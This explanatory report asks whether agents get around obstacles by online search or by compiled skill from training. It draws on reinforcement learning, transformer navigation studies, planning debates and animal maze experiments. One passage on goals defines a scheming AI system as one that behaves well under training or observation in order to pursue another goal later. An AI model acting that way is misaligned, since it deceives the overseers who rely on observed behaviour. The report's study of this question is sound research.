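# Compiled skill and online search as sources of flexible behaviour around obstacles

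## What search and compiled skill are, and why the difference bears on goals

When something blocks the usual route to a goal, people, animals and computer programs often find another. A commuter who finds the bridge closed, for example, takes the tunnel. This ability, called obstacle circumvention, has two possible sources. The agent may search, working out a new route on the spot by considering where various actions would lead. Or it may use compiled skill, which comes from earlier learning and is broad enough to produce the right action in the new situation without comparing routes. The two can look identical from the outside, but they support different conclusions about whether the agent has a goal.

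Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. A policy is a rule that maps a situation to an action, or to probabilities over several actions. A printed list can serve as a policy, but in current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set during training. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. It has a fixed number of steps, one layer of arithmetic after another, however hard the situation is. A value function estimates how well things will turn out from a given situation or after a given action. In chess, it might estimate White's chance of winning.

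Online search means generating possible courses of action at the moment of choice and comparing their predicted results. In a tree search, the program starts from the current situation and uses a model of the world, such as the rules of chess, to build a tree of the available actions, their results, and the actions that could follow. It scores the situations at the ends of the branches, using a value function to estimate the score where the game is not yet over. It then passes the scores back towards the root and plays the first move of the best line.

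Amortized competence, or compiled skill, is skill for which the work of finding good actions was done during training, so that acting takes only one evaluation of a learned function. The word "amortized" comes from accounting, where amortizing a cost means spreading it over time. Here, the computation done in training is spread over every later use of the skill.

### A courier on 25 junctions

Suppose a courier works in a district laid out as a five-by-five grid of junctions, with 40 streets joining neighbouring junctions. Each morning the courier gets a map showing which streets are closed for roadworks. At every junction, the courier needs to know only which way to go next.

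A printed table could supply it, with an entry for every combination of map, position and destination. If roadworks close at most one street, there are 41 possible maps (one with every street open and 40 with a single closure), 25 positions and 25 destinations, so the table has 41 × 25 × 25 = 25,625 entries and would fit in a book. No single closure cuts off a junction in such a grid, so a correct table gets the courier around any closure. If roadworks can close any set of streets, there are 2<sup>40</sup> maps, about 1.1 trillion, and the table needs about 7 × 10<sup>14</sup> entries.

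Alternatively, the courier can carry only that morning's map and search it. The courier marks the junctions one open street away, then those two open streets away, and so on until the destination is marked, then traces the route back to find which street to take first. This procedure, called breadth-first search, examines at most 25 junctions on any of the trillion possible maps. If no route exists, the search will show that too.

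A courier in the north-west corner has a parcel for the junction two streets east, and would usually set off east. One morning, roadworks close the first street on that route. The table's entry for that map, position and destination is "south". The search can only start south, where it finds a route of four streets to the destination, so it also gives "south". An onlooker would see the same detour with either method. Whoever compiled the table may even have run the same search for every entry the night before. The two methods would then differ only in when the computing was done and how much of it was left to do at the junction.

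A neural network trained on sampled maps lies between the table and the search. A programmer might draw a million maps at random, run the search once on each, and train the network to reproduce the first moves. Those are only about one in a million of the possible maps, so on nearly every morning the network gets a map it was not trained on. If it still sends the courier the right way, it must have learned something from the sample that also holds for other maps. That might be a rule of thumb, such as heading for the destination and turning aside at closures, or something much closer to the search. A network could in principle spread a signal outwards from the destination, one street per layer, and read off the first move at the end. That would be a search inside a forward pass, and it would fail on routes with more streets than the network has layers. We can't tell from the training method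 which of these the network does.

Some new maps are harder for a network than others. A network trained only on maps with five closures may cope with a new set of five but fail with twenty. Researchers call a situation out of distribution when it is unlike those in training, but the term means little unless they specify how the situation differs.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, gives the general form of the idea. A situation $x$ poses the problem of finding the option $y$ with the lowest cost $f$:

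$$y^\star(x) \in \arg\min_y f(y;x)$$

Amos has continuous quantities in mind, such as the torques in a robot's joints, but the form suits the courier well enough. There $x$ is the map, position and destination together, $y$ is a route, and $f$ is the route's length. A search tries out values of $y$ and evaluates $f as it goes. An amortized method trains a model to output something close to $y^\star(x)$ directly, for situations drawn from some distribution. Amos calls a model fully amortized if it does not use $f$ after training, and semi-amortized if it does, typically to improve a first guess over several rounds. Amortization can be much faster than solving each problem from scratch. In Amos's example of a small model of handwritten digits, the amortized component handled a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

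One would expect the goal to be represented in the cost function $f$, which scores short routes to the destination well and other routes badly. A fully amortized model can behave as if it were minimizing $f$ without containing $f$.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge brought this distinction into debates about AI safety in 2022. In Millidge's terms, a direct optimizer computes its response afresh for each situation, as a tree search does, while an amortized optimizer applies a function learned from earlier situations and their solutions. Millidge argued that the two differ in how far their behaviour can depart from past behaviour. Given enough computing time, a direct optimizer can choose an action unlike any in its record, because it doesn't use that record in the calculation. For example, a chess program that searches can work from the rules alone if it has a great deal of computing power,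 whereas a network that plays without searching has to learn from millions of games, and its moves in strange positions depend on how its learned function extends beyond those games. Millidge expected the behaviour of amortized agents to stay close to what their training contained, and thought that developers might be able to characterize it before deployment.

Millidge granted that real systems mix search and compiled skill. AlphaGo, the program that defeated a world champion at Go in 2016, runs a tree search, but it uses learned networks to select the moves to examine and to help evaluate the positions reached. The mix can also be hidden, if training builds a search into the learned function. A language model takes each word it produces as input to the next forward pass, so a series of passes can carry out a step-by-step comparison that would not fit into one.

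Staying close to training limits compiled skill very little if a developer has enough computing power to generate training situations of almost every kind. A search can depart from the past only as far as its model of the world allows. A courier whose map omits a footbridge, for example, will never plan a route across it. It seems safer to apply Millidge's distinction to particular computations than to whole systems.

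### What flexible behaviour is evidence for

A scheming AI system behaves well under training or observation so that it can pursue some other goal later. How likely training is to produce such a system depends partly on what a goal is. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) distinguishes goal realism, the view that a goal is a distinct internal thing that produces behaviour, from goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals summarises patterns in behaviour and in the many dispositions behind it.

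An agent that reaches the same end despite one obstacle after another appears to represent that end, meaning that it has an internal state that stands for the outcome sought and that its choice of action depends on. If getting around obstacles always required such a state, every successful detour would be evidence for goal realism, but the evidence is weaker if compiled skill can produce the same detours without one.

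The strength of this evidence depends on how many times more often systems that represent their goal pass the test than systems that don't. Suppose, using invented figures, that systems that represent their goal pass a detour test 90% of the time, and systems that don't pass it 10% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system represents its goal by nine. If broad training raises the second group's pass rate to 60%, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The variety of obstacles in the test also matters, because a policy can store only a limited amount.

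Arguments of this kind tend to conflate three questions: whether the flexibility comes from search at the moment of choice, skill compiled in training, or both; whether the system represents the outcome its behaviour tends to produce; and whether it has a goal.

Suppose the courier's job changes so that every parcel goes to the same depot. The table for single closures shrinks to 41 × 25 = 1,025 entries, nearly all of them compass directions, and it still takes the courier round every closure. But nothing in the table has to represent the depot. An analyst could work out its location from where the directions converge, but the courier can look up a direction without any marker for the depot. A search does need a marker, because it has to check at each junction whether it has reached the depot. If the depot moves one street north, changing the marker redirects the search at once, while the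 table has to be recomputed.

It is still an open question whether either device has a goal. A goal reductionist could say that both do, because both reliably reach the depot. A goal realist would require something inside the device that produces the behaviour, and might still doubt that a destination typed in by somebody else is the device's own goal. One could also say that the only goal belongs to the person who compiled the table.

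### A network trained on Manhattan's streets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks similar to the courier's. They generated routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next direction. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random walks. The networks produced valid routes 96 to 99 per cent of the time for pairs of origin and destination that were not in the training data.

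Vafa and colleagues then replaced the network's turn with a different legal one at random moments and let it continue from there. The streets stayed open, so this tests whether the network can recover from a wrong turn, not whether it can respond to a closed street. The shortest-route network completed 69 per cent of its journeys validly when an average of one turn in a hundred was replaced, and 8 per cent when one in ten was. The random-walk network still completed 97 per cent validly with half its turns replaced.

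The random-walk network was also much larger and saw far more data, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. But a third network, just as large, learned from shortest routes over slightly altered street lengths, and it fell to 3 per cent when one turn in ten was replaced, so size alone does not explain the gap. The more likely reason is that shortest routes never show a driver recovering from a mistake, whereas random walks pass through many places where a sensible driver would not go.

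Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network and found a very good internal map of the city, although Vafa and colleagues had concluded that their networks had no coherent one. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal activity with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. When they edited that activity to shift the encoded position, the next turn usually changed to suit the new position. They also found what they call a goal compass, a pattern of activity that encodes the bearing from the taxi to its destination. Clamping the compass to a chosen bearing made the taxi head that way for the next 12 moves. Removing it left the turns legal but made the network much worse at reaching distant destinations.

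The compass counts as a represented end, though a modest one, because it represents where the destination is and the choice of turn depends on it. One mechanism favours turns that are legal at the current intersection, and the other favours turns that point towards the destination. Neither compares routes, so the compass does not amount to search.

The shortest-route network also has a working goal compass, though it is somewhat less accurate, with an error of about 26 degrees against 18 for the random-walk network. But it encodes few intersections reliably, so Vafa and colleagues' diagnosis of a poor map may still hold. Beckmann and colleagues gave both networks a severe detour test, which forces the least likely legal turn three times in four until barely enough moves remain to finish the journey. The random-walk network completed 63.1 per cent of rides and the shortest-route network practically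 none. A network can therefore represent its goal and still have almost no ability to get round obstacles.

Representing a destination also doesn't determine how single-mindedly a system pursues it. The random-walk network often overshoots and loops back before stopping, like the routes it was trained on. Beckmann and colleagues found a single direction in its internal activity that shifts it between extreme wandering and nearly shortest routes. It is hard to say at which setting, if any, the network has the goal of arriving.

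The network fails in a specific situation, when forced wrong turns leave the taxi at least 60 moves into a ride and still at least 20 from the destination. Training almost never included this situation. The signal for the current position weakens, signals for other intersections interfere with it, and the network may choose a turn where no street exists. It did so on about a quarter of the rides in the severe test. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the correct position signal, success rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, so part of the problem was how the network used its map, rather than the map itself.

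These errors complicate Millidge's expectation that compiled behaviour stays close to past behaviour. The training routes contained no turns into nonexistent streets, so the network departed from its training routes, but not usefully. A breadth-first search with the same map would have found a legal route from each of those positions.

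## Plans for every situation: how much can be worked out in advance

In the late 1980s, AI researchers argued about how much of a robot's behaviour its designers could work out beforehand. Most planning programs of the time took a starting state and a goal, searched for a sequence of actions leading from one to the other, and then carried it out. If something unexpected happened, the rest of the sequence could become useless, and the program had to plan again.

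Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed working out a robot's reactions in advance. The planner gets a goal but no fixed starting state, and it produces a "universal plan" that assigns a reaction to each anticipated situation. The robot repeatedly checks its situation and does what the plan prescribes. In this report's terms, a universal plan is a policy that a planner has compiled.

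The usual illustration was a robot stacking blocks while a baby wanders about and moves them. In Schoppers's patent *Automated plan synthesizer and plan execution method*, the robot may not snatch blocks back, touch the baby or put anything out of the baby's reach. With a universal plan, the robot does not have to replan when the baby moves a block, because the plan already covers the new arrangement.

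Agre and Chapman (*Pengi*, 1987) wanted to do without plans altogether. Their program, Pengi, plays a video game called Pengo. The player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it, and both the penguin and the bees can kick blocks to make them slide (Spector, *Situated Activity*). Pengi chooses each move based on what matters on the screen at that moment. Agre and Chapman reported that it produced "complex, apparently planful activity" without an explicit model of the world.

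### Ginsberg's counting argument

In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg called the approach "an (almost) universally bad idea". He ignores the computation needed to produce a universal plan and considers only how large the finished plan must be.

Suppose the robot has $n$ sensors, each of which reads 0 or 1, and $a$ actuators, each of which is on or off. If every combination of readings can occur, there are $2^n$ situations. The plan must choose one of $2^a$ combinations of actions for each, so the number of possible plans is

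$$(2^a)^{2^n} = 2^{a2^n}.$$

The robot has to store its plan somehow, and Ginsberg supposed that it uses a circuit of $g$ logic gates, each with two inputs and one output. There are 16 types of gate. Each of the $2g$ gate inputs and $a$ actuators takes its signal from one of the $g$ gates or $n$ sensors, so there are at most $16^g(g+n)^{2g+a}$ circuits. A circuit computes only one plan, so there must be at least as many circuits as plans if every plan is to have one. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

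$$4g + (2g+a)\log_2(g+n) \geq a2^n.$$

With one actuator, the number of gates $g$ has to be about 31,000 for 20 sensors and about 15 billion for 40. Each extra sensor nearly doubles the number, which Ginsberg gave as on the order of $2^n$. Nearly all plans need large circuits. With 20 sensors, fewer than one in $2^{572,000}$ of the possible plans can be expressed with 15,000 gates.

Ginsberg also gave examples. Stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake" involves more than 9! situations, or 362,880. In chess, the right move can change completely when one piece stands a square further along, so there is little reason to expect a compact rule. And a person whose blocks the baby keeps moving will soon try something new, such as carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom. (Schoppers's rules forbid the bathroom.)

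Ginsberg noticed that the same count applies to a computer running a planning program, since it is also a collection of gates. No small machine can compute an arbitrary function from situations to actions. Ginsberg still expected planners to succeed because people manage to figure out what to do in a world that behaves fairly predictably. But a predictable world might also allow a small universal plan.

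Ginsberg disputed the claim that an agent could store a response to every situation, but conceded at the end of the article that designers could prepare for all the reasonably likely contingencies, or even the vaguely likely ones.

### A 152-gate program that stacks 45 blocks

In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) replied that the counting argument would also prove vision impossible, because an arbitrary function of a million pixels needs an astronomically large circuit. Vision is feasible because images have structure, and Chapman expected everyday action to have structure too. Chapman also pointed out that a universal plan always gives the same response to the same sensor readings, whereas Pengi can respond differently because its visual system keeps track of things from one moment to the next. A little memory of this kind can greatly reduce the circuitry required.

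To make the point, Chapman spent a day writing Blockhead, a program that solves a harder version of the fruitcake problem, copying any stack of lettered blocks placed in front of it. The demonstration used 45 blocks, which have about $10^{56}$ possible arrangements, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them. The part that makes the decisions has 152 gates.

Blockhead's visual system places a handful of markers on the scene, and the decision circuit receives information only about the marked points. The program first finds the bottom block of the stack it has to copy. It reads its letter, finds another block with that letter and moves a marker to the top of whatever is piled on it. It moves the top block to the table and repeats this until the wanted block is clear. Then it puts that block in place, moves its marker one block up the original stack and starts again. When the marker reaches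 empty space, the copy is complete.

Blockhead never represents most of the arrangement. If five blocks lie on the one it needs, their letters make no difference, so it takes the same action in a vast number of situations. It also does not compare courses of action. It does represent a goal in a limited way, since one marker picks out the next block to copy, and a different model stack would lead it to build a different copy.

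The figure of 152 gates somewhat understates what the program needs, because it leaves out the visual system, which has to find a block with a given letter anywhere in the scene. Chapman did not build that system realistically and gave it direct access to the simulation's data. Ginsberg had already objected that an earlier solution to the fruitcake problem relied on its sensors to solve much of the problem. Blockhead's visual operations are more general than those sensors, but the objection still partly applies.

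The task also lets one routine deal with every obstruction, because moving an unwanted block to the table never makes the goal unreachable. That routine would not work in a puzzle where a careless move can't be undone. Chapman called both the problem and the program trivial. He also conceded that Pengi was specific to its game, did not improve with practice and could not recognise certain kinds of novel situation.

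Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, gave a more moderate defence of universal plans as stores of precomputed reactions, which use more memory to respond faster. Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, found some common ground in the distinction between plans that cover every situation and plans that store the results of earlier planning for some of them.

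### Hard problems with short solutions

A counting argument cannot settle the dispute, because it concerns arbitrary functions and real tasks have structure. A stronger argument would show that no small policy can handle every task in one structured family, even when the rules are simple and the solutions short. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) gave such an argument in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, though it rests on an unproved assumption.

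The argument uses two classes of problem from complexity theory. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP. P/poly contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time with the help of an advice string. The string must be the same for all inputs of a given size, and its length must be polynomial in that size. The weights of a trained network can serve as an advice string because they stay the same from one input to the next.

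Jonsson and colleagues started from an NP-complete problem called 3-satisfiability. A formula contains $n$ variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_5$ is true". The problem is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. They turned it into a planning task with two kinds of action:

- The agent can set a variable to true or to false, and cannot change it afterwards.
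- The agent can tick a clause once one of its conditions holds.

The goal is to have every possible clause ticked, and clauses that are not in the formula start out ticked. The agent can reach the goal exactly when the formula is satisfiable. There are at most $8n^3$ possible clauses, and no action needs repeating, so a solution needs at most $8n^3 + 2n$ actions.

Suppose that for each $n$ there were a policy of polynomial size that ran in polynomial time and always picked a move that leads to the goal whenever the goal is reachable. Anyone could then test a formula for satisfiability by setting up the task and following the policy. With 100 variables, that would take at most 8,000,200 moves, although there are about $10^{30}$ ways to assign the values. The formula would be satisfiable if the policy reached the goal, and unsatisfiable if it got stuck or ran out of moves. The same policy works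 for every formula with $n$ variables, so it counts as advice. Satisfiability would therefore be in P/poly, and so would every other problem in NP.

Most complexity theorists think that NP is not contained in P/poly. If it were, the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite series of apparently harder and harder classes of problems, would collapse to its second level. Nobody has proved this belief, but if it is right, the policy does not exist, so no training method can find it.

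Relaxing either limit removes the barrier. A decision tree with an entry for every state gives the right move quickly but takes up exponential space, while a small planner can find the right move in little memory but may need exponential time. Jonsson and colleagues add that a planner which replans after every move must look for shortest plans. Otherwise it can turn a switch on, make a new plan that begins by turning it off, and repeat this forever.

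A search that must finish in polynomial time is subject to the same barrier as a network, so the theorem does not show that search is inherently better. Search has the advantage that it can run longer on harder cases, which a single forward pass cannot do.

The result also concerns worst cases, so a small, fast policy could still solve nearly every formula anyone is likely to meet and fail only on a few contrived ones. Ginsberg had conceded something close to this. The result describes how the requirements grow with the size of the problem, so it sets no limit for any particular size. It does not apply to tasks with a known fast method, such as the courier's search for an open route.

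A policy can get round obstacles with almost no computation if every move can be undone. Jonsson and colleagues proved that moving at random until a test shows that the goal has been reached will succeed with high probability, given enough moves. The average number needed is at most the number of states times the number of links between them, or 1,000 moves in the courier's district of 25 junctions and 40 streets. In larger problems it can be exponential. An agent that moves this way would pass many detour tests without a map or search, if the tests had no time limit.

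### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A trained network is limited in depth as well as size. A layer does all its calculations at once, so a calculation that depends on another's result usually has to wait for a later layer. A chain of 50 calculations, each using the result of the one before, won't fit into 20 layers unless some shortcut combines several steps. Extra width can sometimes replace depth, but generally by storing answers in advance, and the amount to store can grow exponentially.

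When finding routes, a network can reach much further than it would with a signal that spreads one street per layer. Suppose the first layer lists, for each junction, the junctions one street away. Each later layer can then combine the lists of all the junctions on that list, which doubles the reach to two streets, then four, then eight.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, used this doubling in a result published in November 2026. Their networks receive a list of one-way links between points, a starting point and a target, and output one move at a time. The basic method is depth-first search: move to a linked point not yet visited, and go back a step when there is none. They proved that for every $k \geq 3$, some transformer with $k$ layers can add look-ahead to this method, with a horizon of

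$$L = 1 + 2^{k-3}.$$

The network goes to an unvisited neighbour within $L-1$ moves of the target if there is one, and otherwise follows the basic rule. The first two layers organize the list of links and collect the points one move away, and the last layer selects the next move. With three layers there is no doubling, so $L = 2$, and the network can detect a neighbour that is the target or one move from it. A fourth layer raises $L$ to 3, a fifth raises it to 5, and ten layers give 129.

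The weights in these networks are chosen by hand, so the theorem shows what $k$ layers can do, not what training will produce. It also doesn't rule out another construction with a longer horizon. The network's width has to grow with the number of points. The test checks only whether the target is within range, so the network may choose a neighbour that qualifies but isn't the nearest. Ma and Sojoudi note that a longer horizon does not by itself guarantee a much faster search.

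Their training results are for a two-layer network without look-ahead. They fixed the first layer and trained the second on relabelled copies of a single small graph. The network eventually chose valid moves in all 64,325 test situations, which came from 300 random graphs with 16 points each. Two layers are enough because the network adds each move to its input and can read back where it has been. Training compiled a rule for searching, which the network then applied to graphs it had never seen. If the moves are notes that a system writes before it acts, they amount to an online search spread over many forward passes, but if each move is a real step through the streets, the network is exploring by trial and error.

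### Recovering a model from a policy

Complexity theory limits how much a policy can do, and a separate result concerns what a successful policy must contain. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is competent at enough multi-step goals, an outsider can reconstruct a model of its environment from the agent's choices alone, whatever its architecture or training.

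The theorem has several conditions. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between them don't change. The agent sees the full state, has at least two actions, and always responds in the same way to the same history and goal. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance, where $\delta$ is its failure rate. If $P$ is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, the reconstructed estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

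$$|\hat P - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If an outcome has an even chance and the failure rate is 10 per cent, the error is at most about 0.105 when $n$ is 51 and about 0.011 when $n$ is 5,001. If the outcome is certain, the error is zero.

The reconstruction method in effect offers the agent bets. Suppose a robot faces a sticking door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes. An outsider gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways: press a red button and then have the door open at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or press a blue button and then have it open more than $k$ times. A perfectly competent robot presses blue when $k$ is 6 or less and red when $k$ is 7 or more. From the switch at 7, the outsider can estimate that the door opens on 70 per cent of pushes without ever seeing it.

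This result depends on the depth of the goals, since Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal at every goal concerned only with the next state while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. The outsider also has to be able to set different goals, so the theorem doesn't cover a system with one built-in goal, such as winning a particular game, however flexibly it pursues that goal.

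Recovering a model from an agent's policy does not show that the agent searches. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An analyst could assemble a model of which streets are open from the courier's printed table by looking up the first move between each pair of neighbouring junctions, but the courier looks up one entry at a time and compares no routes.

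Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and do not see the full state, provided that the failure rate is below one half. In one case in the proof, an optimal agent chooses between the two bets and can then move at random, because the goals have no deadline and it will reach the right state sooner or later. Only the choice requires competence, and the agent can make it by knowing which bet is more likely to succeed, without knowing how to get anywhere. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

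## Rats, pigeons and blocked paths: tests that separate habit from planning

Long before there were neural networks to examine, psychologists tried to work out from an animal's choices alone whether it was planning. The leading theories of the early twentieth century held that practising a maze strengthens the connection between what a rat senses at each point (the stimulus) and the movement it makes there (the response). According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a favourite analogy was a telephone switchboard, which joins incoming signals to outgoing ones. The psychologist Edward Tolman thought this account was too simple and argued that rats learn something like a map.

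Reinforcement learning researchers call the two positions model-free and model-based. A model-free learner stores how much reward each action has brought and favours those that brought the most. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and uses that to work out what to do. Model-free learning produces compiled skill. Model-based choice counts as online search only if the learner works this out at the moment of choice, which is hard to establish from behaviour.

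### Three paths to the food

In 1930, Tolman and Honzik built a maze with three paths from an intersection near the start to a box of food. Path 1 was the shortest and Path 3 the longest. Path 2 joined Path 1 partway along, so the two shared their last stretch, while Path 3 reached the food separately. The maze fitted within 1.20 by 1.55 metres.

Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model*, rebuilt Tolman and Honzik's experiment for simulated rats and described its schedule. On the first day, the rats had to run each path once and then explored freely. For the next 13 days, a block closed Path 1 before its junction with Path 2 on ten of the twelve daily runs. The rats ran up to the block, came back to the intersection and learned to take Path 2. On day 15, the experimenters moved the block to the stretch shared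 by Paths 1 and 2, closing both. Tolman and Honzik's rats then tended to take Path 3, whereas a rat that had only learned to take Path 2 after meeting a block would have taken Path 2 again.

Later critics doubted both the experiment and its interpretation. Bouchekioua, Molet and Craddock (2010), in *Tolman et le Conditionnement Pavlovien*, report that Ciancia re-examined the study in 1991 and found serious methodological problems. Ciancia also found that later accounts, including Tolman's own, contained incomplete or incorrect diagrams of the maze and careless reports of the number of trials. But Dove and Thompson had already repeated the experiment in 1943, with the worst of these flaws corrected, and obtained the same result, so the detour itself seems fairly secure.

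A search would explain this behaviour. In Martinet and colleagues' model, a signal starts at the food and spreads through a learned map of the maze, weakening with each step. The simulated rat takes the path along which the signal arrives strongest. This is a breadth-first search, like the courier's. A block in the maze also blocks the signal, so the simulated rat takes Path 3 when the shared stretch is closed. Forty simulated rats made the same choices as the real ones. In a maze four times as large, simulated rats without a second, coarser map no longer preferred the correct detour, because the signal faded into noise on the way.

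Bouchekioua and colleagues explain the same detour by conditioning. During training, the rat learns that Path 2 leads to the shared stretch. On the test day, it learns that the shared stretch leads to a block. The rat links these two associations, so it now associates the entrance to Path 2 with the block and avoids that path. Psychologists have known since 1939 that animals can link separately learned associations, an effect called sensory preconditioning. Under this explanation, the rat doesn't have to compare whole routes, but it must still have stored what comes after Path 2, which is more than a switchboard would hold.

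Results from Tolman's other famous maze have held up less well. In 1946, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained 56 rats to reach food along a winding runway, then blocked it and offered a fan of new paths. Many rats chose one that led almost straight to the food. But a lamp stood behind the food throughout, so the rats could have been heading for the light. In *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, Wilson and Wilson (2018) tested people in a virtual version with no distinctive cue near the goal, and the participants did not choose the most direct corridor. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis, found that the original result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence for shortcuts in this maze.

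### What the pigeons had to know already

An animal can also get round an obstacle by combining skills it learned separately. In 1917, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler reported an experiment in which he hung a banana out of reach of six chimpanzees. They all jumped for it and failed. One then paced about for several minutes, suddenly moved a box towards the banana, climbed onto it and tore the banana down. Köhler took the sudden, smooth solution as a sign of insight, but nobody knew much about what the chimpanzees had done with boxes before.

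In *'Insight' in the pigeon*, Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984) set the same problem for pigeons, whose relevant experience they could control almost completely. They taught the birds to push a small box towards a green spot, which they moved to random places along the wall. Separately, they taught the birds to climb onto a fixed box and peck a toy banana. They also left each bird alone with the banana out of reach until the bird stopped jumping and flying at it. They never rewarded a bird for pushing the box while the banana was present. In the test, the spot was gone, the banana hung 41 cm above the floor, and the box stood away from it.

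The first three birds with this training looked back and forth between banana and box for a while, then rather abruptly began to push the box towards the banana, correcting its course as they went. They stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked. All three finished within two minutes. Eleven birds took part in all, with five training histories:

| Training | Birds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing towards the spot; climbing and pecking; jumping and flying eliminated | 4 | All succeeded, though one took 24 minutes and made progress only once the bright filming lights were turned down |
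| The same, but without eliminating jumping and flying | 1 | Succeeded after about 7 minutes, most of them spent jumping and flying at the banana |
| Aimless pushing; climbing and pecking; jumping and flying eliminated | 2 | Pushed the box all over the chamber; one bird reached the banana after more than 14 minutes |
| Climbing and pecking, but no pushing; jumping and flying eliminated | 2 | Never pushed the box |
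| Pecking, but no climbing; jumping and flying eliminated | 2 | Failed in 10 minutes |

Epstein and colleagues explain each step of the success without planning. At first, the banana and the box prompt competing actions, which makes the bird look puzzled. The bird soon stops reaching for the banana, because reaching never worked before, and pushes the box instead. Once the box is under the banana, the scene matches the one in which the bird learned to climb and peck, so it does both. The researchers admit that they don't know why the birds pushed the box towards the banana, when they had only learned to push it towards a spot. Birds trained to push the box but not to peck the banana did not push towards the banana until they had learned to peck it. The direction of pushing therefore depended on the banana's value to the bird, which is some evidence that the bird represented a goal. *The Spontaneous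 Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon* (Epstein, 1987) reports a follow-up in which the box was behind a door. A pigeon that had separately learned to open doors fetched the box and solved the problem.

Cook and Fowler (2013), in *'Insight' in pigeons*, looked for a test on which a planner and a bird with chained habits would behave differently. They first repeated the original result with two birds. One failed at first, pushing the box around for 20 minutes, often close to the banana, without climbing onto the box. In training it had received its reward the instant the box touched the target, so it may have learned to keep pushing until food came. After a few sessions in which the reward came after a short delay and pushing went unrewarded when the target was absent, it solved the problem in 128 seconds.

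They then offered two boxes. One had a flat top, and the other had a funnel and metal prongs that made it almost impossible to stand on. The birds had learned to push both, but had practised standing only on other boxes. A bird that understood what the box was for should have moved only the flat one. One bird moved both boxes around in two tests and never reached the banana. Another reached it in all three tests, but in the second it moved the useless box 302 cm and the useful one 183 cm. With the flat box alone, the same bird had needed only 24 seconds, and 92 per cent of its pushes had brought the box closer to the banana.

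Cook and Fowler conclude that the birds did not understand how the box served as a means to the banana. That is the more likely interpretation, although the evidence comes from two birds (a third did very little). The birds could tell the boxes apart, as one of them showed in later training, but they had hardly ever tried to stand on the one with prongs. A planner that didn't know prongs prevent standing would make the same mistake.

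### Changing what the reward is worth

In a revaluation test, experimenters change the value of an outcome, or the path to it, and check whether the animal's choices change before it can relearn them. If the animal has only a stored habit, its choices should stay the same at first.

Tolman tried this in 1932, and the result went against the map theory. As Bouchekioua and colleagues describe it, rats learned to go through a white curtain to reach a compartment with food, and to avoid a black curtain that led to a dead end and a shock. Tolman then put them directly into the food compartment and shocked them there. Back at the start, they ran through the white curtain just as before. They began to hesitate only after they had run the maze and been shocked on arrival, and by the third run they all refused to go.

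A stored habit explains this well, and Tolman accepted an explanation of that kind. Bouchekioua and colleagues suggest that the white curtain may instead have become a signal for when the compartment contained food. If so, a rat shocked without passing the curtain would have had no reason to expect a shock on runs that did pass it. The rats would then have failed the test because they had not learned what the experimenter meant to teach them.

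Adams and Dickinson (1981) got the opposite result with a simpler task. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, away from the lever, they let some rats eat pellets and afterwards injected them with lithium chloride to make them ill. Other rats also ate pellets and were made ill, but at separate times. When the lever came back, it delivered no pellets, so the rats could not learn anything new from pressing it. Those that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less. A habit that stored only the action would have continued unchanged, so their pressing must have depended on a stored link between the lever and that particular food, and on the food's current value to them.

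Devaluation tests therefore give better evidence than detour tests that an agent represents its goal. Their evidence that the agent searches for a plan as it acts is much weaker, because an agent can store predictions about outcomes just as it can store actions.

### The successor representation

The computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan described such a store in 1993 and called it the successor representation. For each state $s$, the agent keeps a prediction of how often it will visit every other state $s'$ from then on, with later visits counting for less. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the definition as

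$$M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(s_t=s') \,\middle|\, s_0=s\right],$$

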